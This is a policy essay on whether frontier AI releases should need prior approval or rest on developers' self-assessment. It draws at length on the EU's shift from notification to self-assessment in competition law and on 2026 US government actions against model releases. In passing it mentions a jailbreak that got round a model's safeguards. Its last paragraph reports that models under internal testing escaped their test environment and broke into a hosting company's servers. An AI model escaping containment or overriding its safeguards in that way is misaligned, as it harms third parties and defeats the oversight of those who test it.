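# Moving from prior licensing to self-assessment in AI deployment rules

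## Prior approval, categorical exemption and self-assessment

Governments control risky products and business practices in three basic ways. Under prior approval, such as licensing, the law forbids an activity until an authority permits it, case by case. Under a categorical exemption, an authority publishes a rule that frees every case meeting stated conditions from individual approval. Under self-assessment, a company judges for itself whether it meets the legal test, acts without asking permission, and is liable if it was wrong. Most countries use all three. A new medicine needs approval, a garden shed below a certain height often needs none, and a self-employed plumber works out their own tax bill, which an inspector may later dispute.

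People have disagreed for several years about which arrangement suits the most capable artificial intelligence models. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out voluntary standards, penalties after the fact and licences as separate options, and thought licences justified only for the highest-risk activities. Much of the dispute since then concerns whether to require permission at all. A less familiar question is when a regime that requires permission before each release should begin to exempt whole categories, or let developers judge their own compliance and answer for it later.

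### Who decides, when, and what follows from a mistake

| | Who decides | When | If the decision was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The authority, on each case | Before the activity starts | A mistaken refusal keeps a harmless product off the market; after a mistaken approval, the authority must revoke a permission on which the company relied |
| Categorical exemption | The authority, for the class; the company, on whether its own case belongs there | The authority when it writes the rule, the company before it acts | A company that misread the conditions acted without approval; an authority that drew the class too wide must narrow or withdraw the exemption |
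| Self-assessment | The company, subject to review by an authority or court | The company before it acts, the reviewer afterwards if at all | The conduct was unlawful from the first day, and the company faces an order to stop, a fine or a claim for damages |

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing AI models, defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm may not sell a product, and sometimes may not even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments showing that it is safe. American drug law developed this approach after a disaster in 1937, when S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat without testing it for toxicity. Its laboratory had checked only the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year, Congress required companies to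 submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, Congress extended the limit to 180 days and required clinical trials.

The same proposal goes too far in arguing that a regulator with the power to recall products is an approval regulator in all but name because it can undo any release it dislikes. If the regulator does nothing, a product stays off the market under prior approval but stays on sale under a recall power. An understaffed regulator will often fail to act, so the two powers can produce very different markets even where officials hold identical views about safety.

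Under a categorical exemption, the authority does most of its work when it writes the rule. European Union competition law, which polices agreements between companies that may restrict competition, has a version called the block exemption. According to the recitals of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002), the European Commission, the EU's executive, can declare that the prohibition on restrictive agreements does not apply to a given category of them. The Commission or a national authority can still withdraw the exemption from a particular agreement if it turns out to have effects that the law does not excuse. The exemption is therefore a strong presumption, and a company relying on it carries some risk even if it read every condition correctly.

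For agreements outside any block exemption, the same regulation sets up the simplest form of self-assessment. An agreement that restricts competition is lawful if it meets the conditions for an exception and unlawful otherwise, "no prior decision to that effect being required". The Council of the European Union also split the burden of proof. Whoever alleges a violation must prove that the agreement restricts competition, and the company must then prove that it qualifies for the exception. The company has good reason to record its analysis before it acts, because it may have to defend that analysis years later to people who know what happened.

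Self-assessment differs from self-regulation, though people often confuse the two. Under self-regulation, there is no binding rule. Companies adopt voluntary standards or publish their own account of how they assess and limit severe risks (in AI, a safety framework). A company that falls short of its own document may be embarrassed but has broken no law, and it can rewrite the document. Under self-assessment, the legislature or the authority writes the test, the company only applies it, and a wrong answer has legal consequences. Anderljung and colleagues expected self-regulation alone to be insufficient for frontier models, though they thought it could build standards that later law would draw on. Their objection does not apply to self-assessment, since they treated a binding standard enforced by a supervisor with fines as a separate and stricter option.

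Third-party assessment gives the judgement to an outside body, such as an auditor or a certification company. Its legal effect depends on whether the law requires a certificate before release. If it does, the certifier can block the release, and the arrangement is prior approval by a private body. If the certificate is optional and the company gets one only because it is useful to have on file, the company is still assessing itself and paying an outside body to help.

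### Informing and waiting

Many regimes are called notification regimes, but the word covers two different duties. A company with a duty to inform must tell the authority what it plans to do and may then proceed immediately. A company with a duty to wait must hold off until the authority answers or until a fixed period, which lawyers call a standstill period, ends without an objection. Under the old EU competition rules, by contrast, notification meant submitting agreements for a decision exempting them, which companies could not obtain any other way.

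*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) proposes requirements that tighten as the risks grow. Companies would first notify the government of planned training runs for the most capable models. Regulators could later require a risk assessment before each run, and eventually require approval for particular runs, as they do for rocket launches and certain biological experiments. Only the approval requirement gives the regulator a veto. Under the earlier requirements, a company that has submitted its notice or risk assessment has met its legal duty, and officials who object need some other legal power to stop the run.

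The distinction between filing and approval gets lost even in specialist work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that compares national arrangements, has a single indicator for whether "approval, licensing or filing requirements" apply to high-risk or frontier systems. A country where developers file a form and a country where they wait for a licence can both satisfy it, although the difference matters greatly to a developer ready to launch a model. Some arrangements impose neither duty. Under the US executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may choose to give the government early access to certain models, and the order may not be read as authority for mandatory licensing.

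### Frontier models and deployment gates

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and summarise contracts, unlike a system built only to predict, say, protein shapes. Anderljung and colleagues add danger to the definition, describing a frontier model as a highly capable one that *could* have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They chose "could" deliberately, because a rule about testing has to apply before anyone knows the results.

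Over time, the two definitions come to cover different sets of models. A model that led the field two years ago is no longer at the frontier in relative capability, but it still has whatever dangerous abilities it had then. Regulators who license "the frontier" therefore need to decide whether they are targeting the newest models or the hazardous ones, and their choice affects which models they can later release from licensing.

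A deployment gate is a point at which a model cannot be released until someone gives permission or a stated test is passed. The permission may come from a government or from the developer's own safety staff, so a gate can exist even where the law requires no prior approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes three gates: before training, before the release of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour), and before access through an API (the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model on the developer's servers). A gate before training is strictly a development gate. Its advocates want it because thieves can steal an unreleased model, and because developers use new models internally, sometimes to considerable effect, well before the public sees them.

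The more easily a developer can reverse a release, the less prior approval matters. In a limited preview, the developer gives access to a chosen group and keeps the model on its own machines, so it can close a few accounts and contact the users if something goes wrong. The US order provides for a staged release of this kind. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes it as government access followed by a narrower release to trusted partners, instead of an immediate release to everyone.

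A public release through the developer's servers is also partly reversible. The developer can add safeguards, restrict certain uses or switch the model off, but it cannot retrieve the answers that users have already received, and people can use those answers to train other models. According to Anderljung and colleagues, Stanford researchers used sample outputs from an OpenAI model in March 2023 to train an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. The imitation was not as good as ChatGPT, and the researchers soon took it offline over cost and safety concerns, but the code and instructions for repeating the work stayed public.

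Releasing weights is different in kind because, as *Certified Safe* points out, a trained model amounts to a single computer file, and whoever obtains the file is in practice as well placed as if they had trained the model. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the 234 gallons of Massengill's medicine that remained, but no inspector can collect the copies of a file. Meta did not mean to publish the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023. It gave them to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. This was a limited preview by the number of people Meta had approved, but it had the consequences of a weight release, which suggests that a regulator should care less about how many people receive access than about whether the file leaves the developer's control.

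### One updated model under three regimes

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells access to a frontier model, Model A, which the authority approved in the spring. By autumn the developer has trained an update, Model B, which scores slightly higher on tests of programming and biology. The developer wants to offer Model B to the same customers from the same servers.

Under prior approval, the spring decision covers only Model A. The developer files Model B's test results, runs any further experiments the authority wants, and continues to sell Model A in the meantime. If the authority refuses Model B and it was harmless, customers lose a small improvement and hardly anyone notices, so this kind of error rarely troubles a regulator. If the authority approves Model B and it proves dangerous, the authority has to revoke its own decision while the developer cites the approval in its defence.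 Much depends on what the licence covers. The authority could license the company instead of the model, as Anderljung and colleagues note, and then Model B might need no new permission as long as the company kept to its standards.

Now suppose the authority has published a categorical exemption under which an update to an approved model needs no new approval if its scores on named tests rise by less than a stated margin and the developer gives it no new tools. The developer runs the tests, keeps the results and releases Model B that day. It may have to send the authority a copy of the results, but this duty to inform would not delay the release. If the developer measured the scores incorrectly, it has released an unapproved model. If it measured them correctly and Model B still proves hazardous, the rule is at fault, and the authority withdraws the exemption for Model B.

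Under self-assessment, the law might forbid the release of any model that creates an unreasonable risk of certain listed harms. Model B would not need an approval like the one Model A received in the spring, though the old test results would still be useful evidence. The developer tests Model B, records why it believes the model meets the standard, and releases it without asking for permission. Officials may never review the release. If they challenge it a year later and a court agrees that the risk was unreasonable, the developer will have been breaking the law for that year. An order to withdraw Model B would still work because the model runs on the developer's servers. If the developer had published the weights, the order could shut down the model on those servers but would not remove copies held by others.

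The example may rely too heavily on the word "slightly". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a paper on certifying that AI agents obey the law, warns that rare but harmful behaviour can become much more frequent after minor changes in how a user frames a task, so a small increase in test scores is weak evidence of a small increase in risk. The paper concludes that an agent cleared once needs testing again whenever its autonomy, tools or surroundings change. On that view, Model A itself might need retesting if the developer connected it to a search engine, even if its weights stayed the same. A prior approval regime that followed this advice literally would have to process many more applications.

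### Why competition law is an informative comparison

Volume of this kind wore down the EU's system for agreements between companies, a rare case of a regime that ran prior approval for a long time, deliberately abandoned it and then studied the result. According to the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*, the old procedural rules, Regulation 17, dated from February 1962, Regulation 1/2003 replaced them on 1 May 2004, and the Commission began a full evaluation in March 2022. The *Support Study for the Evaluation of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004* (Steppe, Devroe and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with more than 250 outside lawyers and in-house counsel. Three quarters considered the new rules an overall success, and most were positive about the end of notification, while 35% wanted more guidance from the Commission. Those interviewed advise companies for a living,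 and the Commission was evaluating its own system, so the results are better evidence of whether business could live with self-assessment than of how many harmful agreements went undetected. The subject matter also differs. The Commission can order companies to end an unlawful agreement long after they signed it, and a regulator could do something similar for a model served from the developer's own machines, but not for one whose weights have been published.

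## How EU competition law ended prior notification

The EU's rule against restrictive agreements is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Documents from before May 1999 call it Article 85, and those from the following decade call it Article 81, but the test has stayed the same since six countries signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957. Article 101(1) forbids agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and whose object or effect is to prevent, restrict or distort competition. Such an agreement is void, so no court will enforce it. Article 101(3) then excuses an agreement that restricts competition but does enough good to make up for it. The agreement has to meet all four of these conditions:

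1. It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
4. It does not allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

Suppose a French and a German chemical company close two old plants, build a large new one together and share its output. They no longer compete on production costs, so Article 101(1) probably applies. To rely on Article 101(3), they would have to show that the new plant is cheaper or cleaner, that customers will receive some of the saving, that neither company could have achieved it alone, and that enough rival producers remain. If they have also agreed on selling prices, they will probably fail the third condition, because they could share a plant without fixing prices.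 Most of these judgments are forecasts, and two competent lawyers could easily disagree about them.

The negotiators of the Treaty of Rome could not agree on how agreements should be exempted from its prohibition on restricting competition, according to the European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999), which proposed ending notification. Some delegations wanted a public authority to lift the prohibition case by case, an approach Germany introduced for agreements between competitors in 1957. Others wanted an exception that applied automatically to any agreement meeting the conditions, as French law had provided since 1945. The negotiators settled on a phrase under which the prohibition may be "declared inapplicable", did not specify who would declare it, and left the Council, made up of member states' ministers, to choose a system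 later.

### How Regulation 17 worked

The Council had good reasons to choose authorisation in 1962. Commission officials knew little about the markets they were supposed to supervise, and victims of restrictive agreements rarely thought of complaining to them. Italy and Luxembourg had no competition law, and Belgium and the Netherlands penalised an agreement only from the day an authority found against it. If companies had to notify their agreements, the Commission would learn what they were agreeing to. Giving it the sole power to exempt agreements would ensure a single interpretation of a very general text across six countries. Companies would also get a decision they could rely on.

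Suppose the two chemical companies signed their agreement in January 1965. Under the EEC Council's *Regulation No 17* (1962), the prohibition applied to them from that day, without any prior decision. They did not have to notify the Commission of the agreement, but only the Commission could exempt an agreement of this kind, and only after it had been notified. If the companies thought that they were not restricting competition, they could instead ask for "negative clearance", a certificate that the Commission saw no grounds for action on the facts it had.

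In June the companies notified the Commission of their agreement. From then until the Commission decided, it could not fine them for conduct that stayed within what they had described, even if it later refused the exemption. Fines could otherwise reach one million units of account (the Community's bookkeeping currency) or 10% of a company's annual turnover, if that was higher. The Commission could end this protection early by telling the companies that, after a preliminary examination, it considered the agreement unlawful and an exemption unjustified.

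If the Commission granted the exemption, it set a time limit and could attach conditions. It could backdate the exemption to June but no earlier, so the agreement remained unlawful from January to June even if it deserved exemption. It could revoke the exemption if the facts changed, and could do so retroactively if the companies had deceived it or broken a condition. While the Commission was deciding, a French or German court hearing a dispute between the companies could apply the prohibition but could not grant an exemption. The same was true of a national competition authority, except that it could no longer apply the prohibition once the Commission opened its own procedure.

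The Council acknowledged in the regulation's preamble that restrictive agreements were "probably very numerous" and that the Commission could not examine them all at once. It therefore excused a few categories from notification, including agreements within one country that did not involve imports or exports, certain simple contracts between two parties, and joint research whose results were open to all the participants. Companies with such agreements could notify late, or never, and still receive an exemption backdated to the day they signed.

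In one respect the system was looser than the word "authorisation" suggests, because it had no standstill period. The chemical companies could build their plant and run it for years while their file was pending in Brussels, with no risk of a fine for doing so. They had no enforceable contract in the meantime, however, so if the German partner walked out, the French one might have no remedy. That risk mattered to companies about to share a factory, but it would matter little to an AI developer that wanted to release a model, since a release does not depend on holding a partner to a bargain. The EU gave up a system that had seldom physically stopped a project, so abolishing a rule that bars AI deployment until approval would remove more protection than abolishing notification did.

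Companies notified agreements as a precaution, and by 1967 the Commission had 37,450 cases waiting. A formal exemption required a notice in the Official Journal, time for outsiders to comment, consultation of a committee of national officials, a decision and a second publication. By the 1990s the Commission had to publish in 11 languages. From the early 1970s officials therefore used comfort letters, in which a director in the Commission's competition department told the companies that their agreement seemed either not to restrict competition or to deserve an exemption, and closed the file. The letters did not bind national courts. By the late 1990s the Commission rarely issued formal authorisations and closed more than nine in ten notifications informally, with a letter or with nothing.

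### The Commission's case for abolition

In April 1999 the European Commission proposed to abolish the prior notification system. It argued that a prohibition can work without an authorisation system. The law is aimed only at agreements that restrict competition appreciably and fail the four conditions for exemption. An agreement that meets those conditions does no more harm without official approval than with it, so an authority can leave it alone and act against the others once they are in operation. The Treaty's separate ban on abusing a dominant position, now Article 102, had worked this way since 1962.

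The Commission said that authorisation, which it had insisted on for more than 35 years, had been the only appropriate system at the start and had done its job. It argued that Commission decisions, court judgments and block exemptions had since made the conditions much clearer, that every member state now had a competition authority, and that companies and their lawyers had learned the law. Companies could assess themselves because a regulator had spent decades deciding cases they could learn from. In AI, no authority has a comparable stock of decisions about which risks from a frontier model are acceptable.

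The Commission also argued that notification did not catch the worst offenders. Companies in secret cartels do not notify their agreements. In more than 35 years, the Commission had issued only nine decisions prohibiting a notified agreement that nobody had complained about. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that expected a refusal could avoid a prohibition by changing its agreement before filing it or after talking to officials. Even so, the low number suggests that notification was not a good way to find serious violations.

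In March 1961 the Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other interests, had warned that authorisation might overload the Commission with administrative work and keep it from examining agreements properly. The Commission now conceded that the Committee had been right. Notification also cost companies money for lawyers and for collecting market data, and medium-sized companies felt this most. Some companies that faced lawsuits over their agreements notified them to delay the case, since national courts had no power to apply Article 101(3) and in practice often had to wait for the Commission. The Commission had been urging victims to use national courts since the 1980s, but its monopoly on applying Article 101(3) was one reason they did not.

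Before recommending abolition, the Commission went through several ways of keeping authorisation and making it work better.

| Alternative | What would have changed | Why the Commission rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh the benefits under Article 101(1) | Many beneficial agreements would not count as restrictive, and would need no exemption | It would empty Article 101(3) of its purpose, which only a Treaty amendment could do |
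| Let national authorities grant exemptions | Cases would go to the country most affected, or to national authorities below a turnover threshold | The same notifications would land on more desks, and national rulings might conflict |
| Excuse more agreements from notification | More companies could obtain an exemption reaching back to the day they signed | Only the Commission could still grant exemptions, so national courts would remain blocked |
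| Simplify the procedure | Less translation and lighter consultation | Companies would have more reason to notify if they could expect a formal decision |
| Treat silence as approval | An agreement would be exempt if the Commission did not object within six months | Companies would notify even more, and the Commission lacked the staff to review the files in time |

Contrary to a common assumption about licensing, faster processing may not shorten a long queue. If approval protects the company that obtains it, faster approval attracts more applications, and the queue fills up again. This objection to simpler procedures applies only where filing is optional. If the law required every developer of a frontier model to file before release, faster decisions could not attract developers who would otherwise not have filed.

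Enlargement was the final argument for ending prior notification. The Community had grown from six members to 15 and would soon have more than 20, several of them emerging from planned economies in which agreements between supposed competitors had been normal. The Commission did not believe that one office in Brussels could keep examining each agreement from all of them.

However, it proposed to keep compulsory notification for production joint ventures above a certain size, in which companies pool manufacturing but go on selling separately. The partners invest heavily and integrate their operations so closely that an authority would struggle to separate them afterwards. The rule would have covered our two chemical companies if their plant was big enough. The same reasoning applies well to publishing model weights, which is even harder to undo. The final law did not include this exception,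 and these joint ventures moved to self-assessment along with nearly everything else.

### The German objections

The fiercest criticism came from Germany. The plan's German opponents included Ernst-Joachim Mestmäcker, a leading competition scholar; Arved Deringer, a lawyer who had been the European Parliament's rapporteur on Regulation 17; and the Monopolies Commission, an independent body that advises the German government. Wernhard Möschel presented the Commission's position at a conference in July 1999, published as the Frankfurter Institut's *Perspektiven des Europäischen Kartellrechts* (1999). In his article *Europäische Wettbewerbspolitik auf Abwegen* (1999; roughly, "European competition policy gone astray"), Möschel asked how far the plan changed course and how it would affect the protection of competition.

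Some critics thought the plan illegal. The Treaty allows the prohibition to be "declared inapplicable", which they took to mean that someone must make a declaration. An exception that applied automatically would involve no declaration, so in their view the Council would be amending the Treaty through an ordinary regulation. The critics also doubted that judges could apply the four conditions, which seemed to them more a matter of economic policy than of law.

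The European Commission based its answer on the drafting history. The negotiators had chosen their negative wording because they disagreed, and had told the Council to pick a system that balanced effective supervision against simple administration. Judges had also been applying the ban on abuse of dominance, which is just as vague, for decades. Claus-Dieter Ehlermann, who had run the Commission's competition department until 1995, took its side on legality in *The Modernization of EC Antitrust Policy, A Legal and Cultural Revolution* (2000), though he acknowledged in the title how large a break the reform was. The drafting history supports the Commission's position, although the word "declared" supports the critics. The Council adopted the regulation, and no EU court has struck it down.

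The complaint about transparency was stronger. Without notification, the authorities would no longer see what companies were agreeing, and competitors and customers would lose the published notices that invited them to comment. A system in which an agreement stays in force until somebody challenges it also looks much like the weak systems that Belgium and the Netherlands had when the Council adopted Regulation 17, even if it is still formally a prohibition. The Commission could reply that cartels had never notified, and that outsiders would lose little because it had sent most comfort letters without publishing anything first. It planned to rely on complaints and on inquiries into whole sectors. This reply is fair for cartels but less convincing for agreements whose legality was arguable, which cautious companies had notified and which the Commission would now see only if someone brought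 them to its attention.

The critics also expected inconsistent rulings once 15 national authorities and every civil court could apply the whole of Article 101. The Commission proposed that national authorities should inform it before deciding a case, that it should be able to take over their cases, and that courts should avoid contradicting its decisions. It added that national bodies had been able to apply Article 101(1) alongside it since 1962 and that this had caused very few problems. But seven of the 15 member states had still not given their authorities the power to apply European competition law, so this experience was limited evidence of how often rulings would conflict.

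According to *Revisiting Modernisation* (Kassim and Wright, 2007), most lawyers and political scientists came to believe that the Commission had designed the reform to look like decentralisation while extending its own power over restrictive agreements. Kassim and Wright dispute this view, drawing on original research, but the suspicion is understandable given what the Commission received in exchange for giving up its monopoly.

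### What Regulation 1/2003 put in place

The Council adopted Regulation 1/2003 in December 2002, forty years after Regulation 17, and it took effect on 1 May 2004, when ten new member states joined the EU. Notifications still pending lapsed, while exemptions the Commission had already granted remained valid until they expired. From then on, an agreement between companies was valid from the day they signed it if it met the four conditions for exemption, and void from that day if it did not. Either party could enforce a valid agreement in court, but notifying the Commission no longer protected companies from a fine if their agreement was void.

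Placing the burden of proving the excuse on the company also gave courts a way to resolve doubtful cases. But the Council of the European Union left the standard of proof to national rules. The chemical companies could therefore need stronger proof of the same four conditions in one country than in another.

National authorities and courts gained the power to apply Article 101(3) themselves, so companies could no longer stall a lawsuit by notifying an agreement to the Commission. The regulation included most of the safeguards that the Commission had promised its critics. A national authority has to inform the Commission at least 30 days before it prohibits an agreement, and the Commission can take over the case. National courts may not contradict a Commission decision on the same agreement, and the Commission can submit observations to them. A member state also may not use its own competition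 law to forbid an agreement that Article 101 allows, so a company that has correctly assessed its agreement under European law does not need to assess it again under 25 national laws.

The regulation also strengthened the Commission's powers of investigation. Inspectors can seal offices and records during a search, question employees about facts and documents, and, with a judge's authorisation, search the homes of directors and staff. The Commission had asked for the power to summon anyone with useful information to its premises, but the Council allowed it only to interview people who consent. The Commission can also accept promises from companies under investigation, make them binding, and fine companies that break them.

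The European Commission had described stronger control after the event as an "indispensable corollary" of ending authorisation, and it also planned wider block exemptions and more guidelines. When the EU stopped checking agreements in advance, it replaced one examiner with a network of authorities and courts and gave investigators new powers. By then, four decades of decisions had clarified the meaning of four vague conditions. A government that abolished licences for AI models and left its inspectors as they were would copy only the easiest part of the reform, without the stronger control that the Commission considered indispensable.

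### How the Commission has evaluated the change

The regulation required the Commission to report on its operation after five years, paying particular attention to sector inquiries and to the power to take cases away from national authorities. The Commission published this report in April 2009, together with a longer staff working paper. The report drew on the experience of the Commission and the national authorities, and on comments from companies and lawyers. Such a review can show whether a new procedure is running smoothly, but five years is a short time to judge its effect on competition, since a single large investigation can take most of that time.

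The evaluation that the European Commission published in September 2024 was much more elaborate. The Commission set out to judge the rules on five criteria: effectiveness, efficiency, relevance, coherence, and whether action at EU level added anything. It ran a short public questionnaire and a detailed one in parallel, surveyed the national authorities through their internal network, and held a conference in June 2023 and a workshop that October. It also put an outside study out to tender, for which researchers interviewed lawyers, did desk research, and collected data from the Commission, the national authorities and jurisdictions outside the EU.

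The main weakness of the questionnaires, as of the interviews, is that they reach people who know they have dealt with the rules. A shopper who pays slightly too much because two suppliers misjudged the third condition doesn't know it, and so won't fill in a questionnaire. The national authorities know more, but mainly about the cases that reached them. The obvious way to find out how often self-assessment goes wrong is to draw a random sample of agreements that companies cleared for themselves and test them against the four conditions, but no step in the evaluation did this.

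Cartel enforcement before and after 2004 is hard to compare cleanly. Ten countries joined the EU on the day the new rules took effect, and two years earlier the Commission had rewritten its leniency programme, which waives the fine for the first cartel member to confess. If the authorities found more cartels after 2004, they may have had more staff free to investigate, more countries to cover, or more informants.

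### The revision under way in 2026

The 2024 findings led the Commission to start revising the regulation. In its July 2025 call for evidence, the European Commission (2025) named two main areas for change: parts of its own procedures, and the risk that member states enforce competition law differently. According to the European Commission's *EU Antitrust procedural rules*, the existing tools date from when investigations were done on paper. Investigations also take five years on average, and the Google Shopping case took more than seven, according to Paul, Weiss' *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025), a note by an American law firm. In a fast-moving digital market, the harm may be complete before the Commission reaches a decision.

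Neither area involves bringing back notification or changing the rule that companies assess their own agreements. Twenty years on, the debate in Brussels is about how quickly officials can act against a company that has assessed itself wrongly. The responses have followed the same agenda. *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026), a summary by the German law firm Noerr, counts 73 responses from companies, law firms, associations and others. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, commented mainly on temporary orders, binding promises, complainants' rights and divergence between national laws. It was wary of making temporary orders easier to impose.

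The Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) and Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report*. The MLex article, based on a presentation circulated to member states, reported that the European Parliament would be consulted late in 2026 and that member states would not reach agreement until 2027 at the earliest. Even on that timetable, the self-assessment rules of 2004 remain the law in December 2026.

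## How frontier AI models are cleared for release today

A developer that launches a frontier model worldwide in December 2026 must deal with governments that treat releases quite differently. China requires a security assessment and a filing before the public can use the model, and officials can hold the filing back. The European Union and California leave the judgement to the developer, who must document it and, in California, publish much of it. The US federal government is the hardest to classify because no federal law requires permission to release a model, yet in June 2026 it forced two models off the market in one evening and got another company to postpone a public launch by asking it to.

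### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It grew out of an April announcement by the developer Anthropic about how good its new Mythos model was at hacking, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

Under the text in the Federal Register, federal agencies had 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models scored high enough on the benchmark to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government early access, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would receive the model next.

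The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen might never reach the threshold if it was mediocre at finding software flaws. It would still be a frontier model by Anderljung and colleagues' definition.

The executive order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. Press reports usually describe this as a 30-day review before public release, but the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else. A developer could therefore spend 30 days with the government and several more weeks in a restricted preview without exceeding any period in the order. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* notes that an unsigned earlier draft allowed 90 days. The Brennan Center, a law and policy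 institute, reports that Trump rejected that draft because he thought it would stifle innovation.

The Brennan Center asked who has the final say if government testers and the developer disagree about how serious a weakness is or how to fix it. The order has the NSA director decide whether a model is covered, but assigns no one to decide whether it is safe to release. Because the scheme is voluntary, the developer makes that decision by default.

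### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power against Anthropic. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a letter requiring it to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed to reporters that the letter came from Commerce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a non-profit's lawsuit for the government's records. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable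 way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everybody.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, someone had used the jailbreak to find a small number of minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It accepted that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, but argued that a narrow one did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also said that applying this standard to every developer would almost stop new releases. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not published its account.

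Anthropic had also done much of what the new executive order would encourage. In the weeks before the launch, its staff worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, and together they spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. This did not protect the company afterwards. By contrast, notifying an agreement under Regulation 17 had at least shielded a company from fines while it waited for a decision.

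The government lifted the controls in two steps. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that on 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company of "significant progress" in their talks. Protect Democracy complains that neither the organisations' names nor the criteria for choosing them are public. Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and customers regained access to Fable the next day.

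The changes made in the meantime were fairly small. Anthropic added a filter to block one technique that Amazon researchers had reported, and Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. The government had intervened after release, and the intervention ended with Anthropic making four commitments about working with it. The first one listed by GovConWire, a trade publication for government contractors, was pre-release access to future models and evaluation of them.

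Anthropic said it wanted the government to have the power to stop releases, under a statute and through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the June directive met none of those conditions.

### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. The company had told the government about its plans and the model's capabilities, and at the government's request it first offered a limited preview to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch that day. Officials had to approve access case by case, according to Gao's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration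 had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress quotes all three statements and treats the last as the moment when government approval of releases became a formal practice.

OpenAI's green light was not a formal approval, since there is no published decision, no statement of what officials tested and no list of conditions. It looks more like one of the European Commission's comfort letters, though those were at least sent to the company in writing and based on a file. Nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI was assured it would not receive the sort of letter Anthropic had received two weeks earlier.

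### The unpublished framework

An official told reporters that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with representatives of more than ten companies at the White House, but Gao reports that those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

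Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites people briefed on that meeting. The framework covers only models that are closed (their weights are unpublished), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". While the government reviews a model, the developer limits its own employees' access, keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and no single office runs it. The framework probably won't apply to companies with less advanced models.

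Officials reportedly encouraged companies to bring them models as close to public release as possible. That spares the government from testing early versions that will change. But the developer may then have a finished product waiting, and officials see little of what the model does before that point. A check shortly before public release would have come too late to prevent an incident in July, when models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Protect Democracy, which cites an analysis by the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research.

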